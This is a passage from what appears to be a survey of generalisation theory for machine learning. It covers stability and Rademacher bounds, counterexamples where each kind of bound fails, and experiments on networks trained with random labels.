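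As in the 2002 stability bound, the confidence term is small only if β is well below 1/√n. For the hospital, replacing one record must therefore barely change the learned features, but the classifier on top need not be stable. Foster and colleagues also prove versions based on Feldman and Vondrak's sharper inequalities. These replace the complexity with the diameter of the set, which is roughly the largest difference in loss between two of its members and is often large.

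Another application is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. Let f_S be the complex model and let H_S contain every simple model whose predictions lie within a fixed distance of those of f_S. If replacing one record changes f_S only slightly, H_S also changes only slightly, so β is small. H_S may still be wide, and the choice of a simple model within it may be unstable.

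Bagging also fits this framework if the hospital uses the same records to train the models and to choose their weights in the average. Suppose each model trains on 10 records, there are very many models, and none gets more than twice the average weight. For predictions between 0 and 1 and absolute error, the bound on the generalisation gap at 95% confidence is about 0.90 with 10,000 records and 0.10 with a million, however unstable the learner is.

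### All the models that swapping could produce

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, consider a learner that outputs a single model. They pair up the records of two samples of size n and train the learner on every dataset formed by choosing one record from each pair, which gives at most 2^n models. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of this finite set of models on one of the two samples. The expected generalisation gap is at most twice the average of this complexity.

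If all 2^n models behave differently, Massart's lemma gives a bound of 1.18 on the expected gap, which is vacuous for zero-one loss. The method is useful when many choices lead to the same model. For example, if a straight line can separate the two diagnoses, the line with the widest margin depends on at most three records. Two samples of 10,000 records contain about 1.3 trillion triples, so the bound on the expected gap is 0.075. Uniform stability gives no useful bound here because γ is 1 for this learner under zero-one loss.

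Sachs and colleagues also apply the method to SGD on smooth, strongly convex losses, where the effect of early steps fades. The last m draws determine the final weights up to a tiny error, so only 2^m models enter the bound. With 10,000 records, losses between 0 and 1, L = 1, curvature 0.1, smoothness 1, step size 1 and weights in a ball of radius 1, m is 202 and the bound on the expected gap is 0.24, compared with a stability bound of 0.002 for the same run. Sachs and colleagues leave open how their complexity measure relates to stability in general.

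Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, object that both of these complexities are impractical to compute because they involve training on all 2^n mixtures. A few random mixtures might give a fair estimate of Rad*, but each needs a new training run, and the estimate still requires a second sample as large as the first. A hospital with 10,000 spare records could test its model on them instead.

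Their other objection is that hypothesis set stability makes no allowance for unlucky random draws. SGD is stable on average over its draws, but an unlucky order can move the weights much further.

### Random set stability

Tuci and colleagues bound the largest gap over the set W of all weights that a training run visits. W depends on the sample and on the random draws. It has random set stability β if, when J examples are replaced, any weights chosen from W have a counterpart in the new set whose loss at any given point differs by at most Jβ, on average over the random draws. For any J that divides n, they prove

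E[sup_{w∈W} (R(w) − R_S(w))] ≤ 2E[Rad_J(W)] + 2Jβ,

where Rad_J(W) is the Rademacher complexity of the losses of W on J fresh examples.

The proof divides the sample into blocks of J examples. Let w be the visited weights with the largest gap. This gap is the average over blocks of the loss of w on J fresh examples minus its loss on the block. For each block separately, the proof swaps the block's examples for new ones, retrains, and replaces w with its counterpart in the new set of visited weights. Replacing w changes each of the two losses by at most Jβ on average, which gives the term 2Jβ. The new set does not depend on the block's original examples, so the usual ghost-sample argument bounds the remaining difference by 2Rad_J(W).

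Setting J = 1 recovers a stability bound. If W contains only the final weights, the complexity is zero because there is only one function, and the limit is 2β, twice the limit from the swapping argument. Setting J = n recovers the ordinary Rademacher bound, because a fixed class has β = 0 and only 2Rad(ℓ∘H) remains.

For a set that training produces, the best J lies in between. More fresh examples make the complexity smaller, roughly as 1/√J, but the proof must then exchange more training examples at once. If the run visits T settings of the weights and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma turns the bound into

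2√(2 ln T/J) + 2Jβ.

The bound is smallest at J = (ln T/(2β²))^(1/3), where it is about 4.8(β ln T)^(1/3). If β is of order 1/n, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3), ignoring the logarithmic factor.

Proving that β is small is difficult. Tuci and colleagues show that β is at most the sum of the stability limits for all the visited weights. For the hospital's logistic regression with step size 0.01, this sum is 100 after one pass over the records, which is too large to be a useful bound.

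When each visited model is uniformly stable, a direct argument gives a tighter bound. Suppose the hospital saves ten models, each with γ = 0.0001 whatever the order of the records. Then β is at most 0.001, and the bound above is 0.63 at the best J. Summing the mean-square bound from the stability section over the ten models limits the expected largest gap to 0.016. Random set stability could still work better when two runs pass through similar weights at different times, because it can match a model from one run with a model from a different step of the other.

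T also counts 500 nearly identical settings as 500 different ones. Tuci and colleagues therefore prove versions that replace T with a geometric measure, such as the total length of the shortest tree that joins all the visited weights. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies random set stability to the random attractor, the set of weights towards which training moves in the long run.

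### Measurements on two networks

Tuci and colleagues estimated β for two models. A vision transformer with 1.2 million parameters classified CIFAR-100 images into 100 categories, and GraphSAGE, a graph neural network with 0.2 million parameters, classified MNIST digits represented as graphs of image regions. The researchers trained each model, then continued training for 500 steps on new data and recorded the largest difference between test and training error during those steps.

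To estimate β, they replaced 50 training examples, repeated the 500 steps and compared the two sets of weights, using five random seeds per setting. In the table, gaps and bounds are in percentage points of error. The last column is the minimum over J of 2√(2 ln T/J) + 2Jβ for the measured β, ignoring the requirement that J divide n.

| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | β × 10,000 | Largest measured gap | Reported bound | Bound at the best J |
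|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.0001 | 64 | 4.72 | 10.2 | 104 | 68 |
| Vision transformer | 0.0001 | 128 | 5.52 | 12.8 | 105 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00001 | 64 | 2.16 | 7.2 | 68 | 53 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00001 | 128 | 2.24 | 6.4 | 69 | 53 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0001 | 64 | 2.56 | 5.5 | 76 | 56 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0001 | 128 | 2.64 | 5.2 | 76 | 56 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.00001 | 64 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 48 | 35 |
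| GraphSAGE | 0.00001 | 128 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 49 | 38 |

The reported bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps. They are larger than necessary because the formula that Tuci and colleagues use for the best J divides by (ln T)^(1/3) instead of multiplying by it. Massart's lemma is also loose by a factor of 2 here, since the loss lies between 0 and 1. Correcting both would lower the bounds to between 22 and 45 points.

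For each network, the lower learning rate gave a smaller β and a smaller gap. This pattern did not hold across networks. GraphSAGE at the higher learning rate had a larger β but a smaller gap than the transformer at the lower learning rate.

The estimates of β are optimistic, as Tuci and colleagues acknowledge, because the definition covers every possible example but they tested at most 500 training examples and 500 unseen ones. They also average the change in loss over the tested examples instead of taking the largest. In the first row, replacing 50 examples changed the loss on about 2.4% of the tested images. If a single borderline image changed from right to wrong in half of the runs, β would be at least 0.01, and the bound would exceed 100 points for every J.

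The procedure also leaves out the 50 exchanged examples, although the proof uses the change in loss at exactly those examples, where a network that memorises its data changes most. The nearest-neighbour rule with coin-toss diagnoses would look almost perfectly stable in this test, despite its generalisation gap of 50 points.

Even with the true β, the bound would hold only on average over samples and training runs. If the largest gap is never negative, Markov's inequality gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence, but it is 20 times larger, which makes every bound in the table useless.

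## Counterexamples: where each kind of bound must fail

Sharper proofs could tighten some loose bounds, such as those that Tuci and colleagues reported, but they would not help on problems where the quantity being bounded is itself large. Theorists have constructed such problems for both Rademacher complexity and algorithmic stability, as well as problems on which every bound of a certain kind is loose.

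### A measurement that nobody took

Suppose a patient record has room for d measurements, and the hospital takes each one with probability 1/2. It wants to describe a typical patient by a vector w of length at most 1. The loss is the distance between w and the patient, counting only the measurements taken:

ℓ(w, z) = √(Σ_j α_j (w_j − x_j)²).

Here x_j is the patient's j-th value, and α_j is 1 if the hospital measured it and 0 if not. The loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in w. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses this loss to show that ERM can fail on a problem that another learner solves.

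Let every value x_j be 0. The best w is then the zero vector, which has no loss. A given measurement is missing from all n records with probability 2^(−n). If d = 2^n, the probability that at least one of the d measurements is missing from all n records is about 0.63. With ten records, d is 1,024. Let w be 1 in the coordinate of a measurement missing from all n records and 0 elsewhere. Its training risk is 0, which makes it an ERM, but half of future patients will have that measurement, so its population risk is 1/2.

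The zero vector is also an ERM here, so an algorithm that happened to choose it would avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by moving to infinitely many dimensions and adding 0.01·Σ 2^(−j)(w_j − 1)² to the loss. This term pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1, and no other term in the training loss opposes it in a coordinate that no record covers. The ERM is now unique and has length 1, however many records there are. Every vector of length 1 has a population risk of at least 1/2, while the zero vector's is at most 0.01.

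Regularised ERM solves the same problem, because stability bounds its expected excess risk for any convex, Lipschitz loss in any number of dimensions. With 10,000 training examples, the bound is about 0.02.

Uniform convergence cannot explain this success. The penalty adds the same amount to the bad vector's training risk and population risk, so they remain 1/2 apart. Since the expected largest gap between the two risks is at most 2Rad(ℓ∘H), the Rademacher complexity is at least 1/4 for every n. Linear predictors avoid this problem because their loss depends on w only through the single score w·x, as the contraction lemma requires.

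A norm limit cannot replace the penalty either, even though both gave the same guarantee for linear predictors. If every value is 0, a limit of r still allows a vector with risk r/2, so r has to shrink towards 0. If every patient instead has the value 1 for the first measurement, r has to be close to 1, and the hospital does not know in advance which case it is in.

### How many examples each method needs

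The counterexample needs exponentially many dimensions. In *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) settled how many samples empirical risk minimisation needs in d dimensions, for convex 1-Lipschitz losses on vectors of length at most 1. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Examples needed | For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
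|---|---|---|
| Training and population risk within ε for every w | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Excess risk at most ε for every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Excess risk at most ε for regularised ERM | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

Feldman proved in 2016 that the first two guarantees need at least this many examples. Carmon and colleagues later proved that the number in the second row is also enough, so even the worst ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence does.

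Convexity reduces the number of examples needed. Subtracting from each loss its tangent at the best parameters w* leaves a remainder that is never negative. If w* lies inside the ball, the mean of this remainder at any w is the excess risk of w. Distinguishing coins that land heads with probability 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but distinguishing probabilities ε and 2ε takes only about 1/ε. The remainders resemble the second pair of coins, so checking about (1/ε)^d candidate vectors takes d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The tangents add only 1/ε² examples, because they all depend on one average gradient.

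In Feldman's 2016 construction, some ERMs fail and others succeed. He asked whether every ERM could fail in a dimension proportional to n. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs such a problem with d = 6n. The problem's ERM is unique, and with probability at least 1/2 its excess risk is above a constant independent of n.

Every w whose training risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum also fails, including the one gradient descent reaches if it runs for long enough. For 10,000 records, n^(−3/2) is one millionth. The regularised learner succeeds on every such problem, and its training risk may be as much as 0.01 above the minimum. On the problem that Burla and Livni construct, a learner has to stop well short of the best fit, but they point out that this is a worst case and that many convex problems do not behave this way.

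### Learnability and stability

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a problem learnable if some learner's expected excess risk tends to 0 as n grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution. In classification, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and ERM then works. Their own theorem covers any bounded loss. A problem is learnable if and only if it has a learner with two properties:

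- Its training risk approaches the lowest in the class as n grows, for every distribution.
- It is stable, in the sense that replacing one example changes the loss at any point by an amount that tends to 0, averaged over the n positions in the sample.

Such a learner works because the swapping argument limits its expected gap, and its training risk is close to the lowest in the class.

For the converse, take any learner whose excess risk tends to 0 and run it on only √n of the n records. Replacing an unused record changes nothing, so the change averaged over all n records is at most M/√n. With 10,000 records, for example, the learner uses 100 and has a stability of at most 0.01M. Its excess risk is that of the original learner on √n records, which still tends to 0 as n grows.

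The remaining step is to show that its training risk is close to the minimum. Suppose we run the original learner on a small random subset of the n records. The subset is a sample from D and also a sample from the records. Because the learner works for every distribution, its output is close to the best possible on both the population and the records. Most records lie outside the subset and act as held-out data, so the output has nearly the same risk on the records as on the population. The lowest training risk is therefore close to the lowest population risk. A learner with a small gap and a small excess risk must then have a training risk near the minimum.

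The theorem says that a stable learner exists, and the one constructed in its proof ignores most of the data. It does not imply that every good learner is stable. For example, suppose that each patient has a random ID number, a hypothesis is a finite list of IDs, and the loss is 1 for patients on the list and 0 for everyone else. A learner that returns the training patients' IDs has a training risk of 1 and a population risk of 0, which is the lowest possible. Replacing one record takes that patient off the list and changes their loss from 1 to 0, so the learner is unstable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this learner, with an extra rule for samples that contain duplicates, works for every distribution.

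### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for a classification problem to be learnable, but may not explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) give an example with a linear classifier in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

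Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and one marker is +0.02 for patients with the disease and −0.02 for the rest. Each record also contains D = 10 million irrelevant features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The learner starts at w = 0 and adds y_i x_i for each of n = 10,000 records, which amounts to one pass of gradient descent on a linear loss.

For a new patient, the marker contributes 4 to the margin, and the irrelevant features add noise with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or about 1. The classifier therefore misdiagnoses about 4 new patients in 100,000. For a training patient, w contains that patient's own irrelevant features, which add another 32, so all training margins are close to 36 and the training error is 0.

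Reversing the sign of every irrelevant feature in the training sample S gives a new sample S′. The margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every record in S′ wrong. Yet S′ is as probable as S, because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric.

Nagarajan and Kolter consider the tightest possible form of uniform convergence, which leaves out a fraction δ of all samples and restricts the class to the classifiers that the learner produces from the rest. If δ is at most 1/4, the omitted samples cannot include one from every pair S and S′, so both samples in some pair remain. The class contains the classifier trained on S, whose error is 100% on S′ and almost 0 on the population. Any uniform-convergence bound is therefore close to 1, although every classifier in the class is accurate.

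The largest gap here is in the harmless direction, since the error on S′ is far above the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument does not rule out a one-sided bound, but they know of no easy way to make existing techniques one-sided. Their argument does apply to Rademacher complexity, because the ghost-sample proof limits the gaps in both directions by the same 2Rad(ℓ∘H). The usual norm formula also fails. The weights have norm 600, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the complexity term is 1.9. This term does not shrink with more data, because the norm grows as √n.

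On-average stability gives a useful bound in this example. Replacing a patient's record lowers the margin at that patient from about 36 to about 4, but the diagnosis is still right in all but 4 of 100,000 cases. By the swapping argument, this error rate is exactly the expected generalisation gap. Uniform stability gives no useful bound, because γ is 1 for this learner under zero-one loss.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units on two classes of points, which lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. To build S′, they moved every training point to the other sphere and reversed its label. The trained network misclassified all of S′, even with about 60,000 training points, while its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions near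 the training points. They leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Norms that grow with the data

The norm in the linear example grows with n, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that norms in ordinary networks do too. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST digits by SGD with one example per step. Each run stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

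| Quantity | Change with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls to 37% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | at least 2.5 times larger |
| Product of the spectral norms | n | 10 times larger |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | at least 4.8 times larger |

The last row covers the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues. Both divide by √n, but the norms grow faster than √n, so both bounds grow with n. By contrast, a crude bound based on the number of parameters shrinks as 1/√n.

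Measuring distances from the average trained network instead of the starting weights would not help, because the distance between networks trained on two independent samples also grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth depends on how the network is trained. These measurements count against bounds based on weight norms, but only the construction with S and S′ rules out every form of two-sided uniform convergence.

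### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still do most of the work if it applies to a surrogate, a simpler hypothesis close to the learned one. Let h be the learned classifier and g the surrogate. Then

R(h) = R_S(g) + [R(g) − R_S(g)] + [R(h) − R(g)].

In the linear example, g can be the same classifier with the weights on the irrelevant features set to zero. It makes no training errors and belongs to a class with only two prediction rules, because only the sign of the marker's weight matters. The middle term is therefore at most 0.014 with 95% confidence. The last term is the 4 in 100,000 caused by the irrelevant features, so the true error rate of h is at most about 1.4%.

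Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this simplified classifier. They say that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises, and their theorem shows that no uniform-convergence bound extends to the original. The surrogate argument does cover the original, but its last term requires a separate proof. In this example, that proof relies on the irrelevant features being Gaussian noise, which cannot be established from the training error alone.

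Koehler and colleagues replied in 2021 by comparing only models with zero training error. The classifier trained on S does not fit S′, so the troublesome pair no longer counts. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they proved that in favourable cases every w that fits the sample exactly and has norm at most Λ has a population risk of at most about

Λ²τ/n,

where τ is the total variance of the inputs outside a few high-variance directions.

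Suppose, for example, that the labels are pure noise with variance σ², and that the inputs vary equally in far more than n directions. The smallest weights that fit the noise exactly have a squared norm of about nσ²/τ. Substituting this for Λ² gives a bound of about σ², the lowest possible risk. The norm-based bound therefore shows that the learner's excess risk is close to 0 even though it memorises noise. This works only because the formula has no constant in front. A factor of 2 would give 2σ², which would not show that the excess risk vanishes.

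### Noisy labels and rare cases

Memorising noise limits stability in a different way. If 10% of diagnoses are wrong at random, every classifier has a true error rate of at least 10% on such labels. A learner that fits its training labels exactly has no training error, so its generalisation gap, and therefore its γ, is at least 0.1 for every n. In the regression example, replacing a patient's record changes the prediction for that patient from the recorded label to about 0. The generalisation gap is about σ² even though the excess risk is close to 0.

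No valid bound could show that this gap is small. But proofs by stability usually rely on γ shrinking with n, which it cannot do here. Exact fitting does not always have this effect. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies when deep networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights are stable.

Feldman argued in 2020 that rare cases can make an accurate learner unstable even when every label is correct. Suppose a fifth of patients have one of 2,000 rare conditions, each found in one patient in 10,000. Everyone with the same condition responds to a drug in the same way, but each condition has a 50% chance of responding, independently of the others. The learner predicts correctly for all other patients. Among 10,000 records, about 736 of the rare conditions appear exactly once and about 736 do not appear.

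A learner that ignores the rare conditions is wrong for half of these patients. Its error rate is about 10% on both the training records and new patients, so its gap is close to 0. A learner that stores the response for every condition it has seen makes no training errors. On new patients, it is wrong only for half of those whose conditions were missing from the records, so its error rate is 3.7%.

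A uniformly stable learner with small γ cannot come close to the 3.7% error rate of the learner that stores every response. If a condition appears in k records, reversing the response in all of them changes the expected loss at any point by at most kγ. Since both responses were equally likely beforehand, the learner is wrong about this condition with probability at least (1 − kγ)/2. Since k averages 1, the overall error rate is at least 0.1 × (1 − γ), which is 9.9% when γ = 0.01. Matching 3.7% would require γ of at least 0.63.

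The Rademacher route does better here. For the class of rules that are right about common patients and can store any response for each rare condition, it bounds the expected gap by about 13.5 percentage points. This bound is almost four times the true gap of 3.7 points, but it is not vacuous, while uniform stability gives γ = 1 for the learner that stores everything.

Feldman's argument also covers conditions whose frequencies are unknown. If frequencies vary widely and many are small, a condition that appears once in the sample typically has a frequency of order 1/n, so each such example that the learner does not fit adds error of about that order. The argument is strongest when rare cases have nothing in common with the rest of the data. If the hospital could predict the response to a drug from similar conditions, it would not need to memorise individual patients.

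### Bounds that depend only on the sample and the learned model

Norm-based and margin-based bounds depend on the learned model and the training sample, but not on how the learner found that model. In 2021, Bartlett and Long studied such bounds for linear regression with the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. They proved that any valid bound that depends only on the learned weights, n and δ, and that meets a mild condition on how it changes with n, stays above a constant on some distributions where the true excess risk tends to 0. This result does not apply to the bound of Koehler and colleagues because that bound also uses the variance of the inputs.

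*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit, which covers bounds that depend on the hypothesis class, the sample and the learned hypothesis. A bound is uniformly tight if, for every learner and every distribution, it is close to the population risk with high probability. If the class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, no such bound is uniformly tight, and every estimate of the population risk is off by at least about 1/8 in a large share of cases.

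The proof takes d points that the class can label in every possible way, and picks the correct labelling at random. New examples come equally often from each point. Now compare two situations:

- The learner always returns one particular labelling if it fits the sample, and that labelling happens to be the correct one. The population risk is 0.
- The learner picks at random among all labellings that fit the sample. It has seen at most half of the points and guesses the others, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

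In both situations, every sample is equally likely and, given the sample, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be learned. An estimate computed from the sample and the learned labelling therefore has the same distribution in both situations, so it cannot be close to 0 in one and close to 1/4 in the other. A valid upper bound must be large enough to cover the guesser's error, which makes it loose for the lucky learner.

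Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with a set of natural images, half of which form the training sample. Even in this setting, a bound cannot be uniformly tight unless it assumes something about how the images relate to their labels. Gastpar and colleagues think the result covers VC bounds, Rademacher bounds and bounds based on spectral or Frobenius norms for large networks, but acknowledge that others may disagree. A held-out set avoids the problem because it contains examples the learner has not used.

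The result does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network on real data. Real labels are not random, and training does not pick uniformly from all the networks that fit the data. As Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge, a bound can arguably be useful without being tight for every learner.

### Bounds that also use the learning algorithm

An algorithm-dependent bound can distinguish those two learners. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a learner does well on some of the distributions in a sufficiently rich setting, no bound for that learner is tight on every distribution there.

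In one example, each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10. A rule computes the label by multiplying each number by a fixed coefficient, adding the results and taking the remainder after division by 11. Any two different rules agree on exactly 1/11 of inputs, so a learned rule has a population risk of either 0 or 10/11.

With fewer than d examples, several rules fit the sample, and the learner needs a way to choose among them. Suppose it gives priority to a set of 11^n rules and returns one of these whenever one fits. If the true rule is in this set, the learner will usually find it. If the true rule is outside the set, the sample will look much the same, and one of the priority rules will usually fit it anyway. The learner will then return that rule, which has risk 10/11.

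Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for some distributions with eleven labels, no estimate comes within 0.45 of the population risk with probability above 0.6, even if it uses a complete description of the algorithm. Guessing either 0 or 10/11 by coin toss would be right half the time. With two labels, the rules are parity functions, which check whether the sum of certain bits is odd, and any estimate is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14.

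Neural networks can represent parity functions, and SGD provably learns a subset of them on some architectures, so the result applies to at least some networks. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which distributions a bound for overparameterised models is meant for, or making an assumption about the algorithm that rules out this trade-off.

### Which learners have tight bounds

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), a later paper by the same group, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues study which learners have tight bounds on a given family of distributions. They draw a distribution at random from the family, then a sample from that distribution. A learner has a tight bound if some estimate based on the sample is within ε of the population risk with probability at least 1 − δ. This is weaker than uniform tightness, because the estimate may fail on a few distributions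 in the family.

Some learners fail even this test. One example uses a class of about 2^n functions with values ±1, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs. The learner returns a function from the class that fits the sample whenever one exists. If one of the functions generates the labels, each wrong function fits n examples with probability about 2^(−n), so on average about one wrong function fits along with the right one. The learner's risk is 0 if it picks the right function and about 1/2 otherwise.

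If the functions are random, a calculation shows that even the best estimate is off by about 1/4 or more in 26% of cases. The theorem guarantees at least 16% for any set of functions that are nearly unrelated in this way, with a suitable family of distributions. Such a learner is unstable because replacing one example can rule out its chosen function and make it switch to an unrelated one.

Learners whose loss barely changes when several examples are removed do have tight bounds. A direct estimate shows why. Suppose the hospital removes 1,000 of its 10,000 records, retrains on the rest and tests the new model on the removed records. With 95% confidence, the test error is within 0.043 of the new model's true error. If removing the records changes the true error by at most 0.01, the test error is within 0.053 of the original model's true error. This estimate requires knowing that the learner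 is stable, and it is closer to a held-out test than to a bound like γ.

A bound that is tight in this sense can be uninformative. If a learner picks the best of a million coin-tossing predictors, an estimate of 50% is perfectly tight, however large the generalisation gap.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the learner's loss. The population risk can vary even when the sample is fixed, because several distributions in the family could have produced that sample. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average risk over those distributions, and the conditional variance is that error. If the variance is small, Chebyshev's inequality turns the estimate into a tight bound.

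Any class of VC dimension d has a subset of functions and a family of distributions on which unstable learners have no tight bound, provided the sample size n is at most √d/10. For d = 1,000,000, that is only 100 examples. The paper leaves open whether the same limit holds for sample sizes between about √d and d.

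## Experiments and computed bounds on trained networks

Theorists chose the data and learners in the counterexamples above to make a bound fail. Experiments on ordinary networks can show whether the bounds also fail in practice. The best-known experiment changes only the training labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on correct labels and again on labels drawn at random. They used CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), with the same architecture, optimiser and learning rates for both sets of labels. The table gives error rates in percent, with weight decay, dropout and data augmentation switched off.

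| Network | Data | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |
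| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 40.2 | 4.8 | 99.9 |

Random guessing has an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network therefore has a generalisation gap of 90 points with random labels, compared with 14 with the true labels, although the network and training procedure are the same.

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when the researchers replaced every image with random pixels. Those runs began to converge sooner than the runs with random labels, perhaps because random images lie further apart than natural images of the same class. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels.

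Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d inputs. They project the examples onto a direction in which no two coincide, sort them, and set each hidden unit's threshold just below one of the sorted examples. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be chosen to match the labels one at a time. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

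### What random labels do to each bound

Rademacher complexity measures how well a function class can fit random labels. In a two-class version of the problem, a class that matches nearly every pattern of random signs has an empirical complexity close to 1, which makes the main theorem's bound vacuous. Training runs can only underestimate the complexity, but a lower bound near 1 is enough to show this.

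Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform stability fails for a different reason. Its definition takes the worst case over all samples, including those with random labels, so γ is the same whatever labels the network is trained on. For the small Inception network and zero-one loss, the expected gap on random labels is about 0.9, so γ is at least 0.9. The bound for the true labels is therefore also at least 0.9, although the actual gap on the true labels is 0.14.

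The random-label experiment rules out the obvious explanation for good generalisation, that training effectively uses only a simple part of the class, if that part is the same for all labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited to such a part would have a high training error on random labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the original paper, turns this into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure with the same value on natural and randomised data cannot explain the difference in generalisation between them.

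Explicit regularisation does not restrict these networks to simple functions either. Random cropping and weight decay together lowered the small Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%, a useful improvement but much smaller than the difference in test error between training on true and random labels. On ImageNet, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay.

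### Norms and data-dependent stability as replies

Limiting the norm can stop a class from fitting arbitrary labels, at least in the linear case. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and linear predictors of norm at most Λ can fit any labelling of n training examples with margin 1. The class then has a Rademacher complexity of at least 1. Since its complexity is at most Λ/√n, Λ must be at least √n, or about 224 for 50,000 examples. Correct labels may need a norm of only 5. A bound that uses the norm reached in training would then be about 45 times smaller for the correct labels than for labels that need a norm of 224.

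*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues on networks trained with true and random labels. Sharpness, meaning how much the training loss rises when the weights are slightly perturbed, did not explain all the differences in generalisation, but sharpness combined with the L2 norm of the weights explained them better. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay prevented AlexNet from converging on random labels, although the other CIFAR-10 networks they tried still fitted them.

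But a norm that separates true labels from random ones may still rank two good models incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues trained a kernel method to fit the MNIST digits exactly with the smallest possible weight norm, which was about 220, and the test error was 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. A Gaussian kernel gives every input length 1 in its feature space, so if we treat each model as a two-class predictor with a margin of 1, the complexity term in the bound is 2Λ/√n, where Λ is the norm. With 60,000 examples, this term is 1.8 for the first model and 3.2 for the second, so both bounds are vacuous and the more accurate model has the larger one.

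Stability can also distinguish true labels from random ones if its definition averages over the data. By the swapping argument, the expected gap equals the average change in loss at a replaced example. With random labels, a network that has not trained on an image can only guess its label, so replacing the image in the training set raises the average loss on it from 0 to 0.9. With true labels, the average change is 0.14. This notion of stability is therefore exact, but Zhang and colleagues say that it has been difficult to use effectively. A proof has to bound the average change without measuring it, as Kuzborskij and Lampert do for SGD under restrictive conditions.

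### Ranking ten thousand networks

Even a vacuous bound might be useful if it rose and fell with the true generalisation gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested this for more than 40 measures. The study trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three settings each of batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeat runs and a second dataset of house-number photographs brought the total above 10,000. Training stopped when a network's loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss could not predict the gap.

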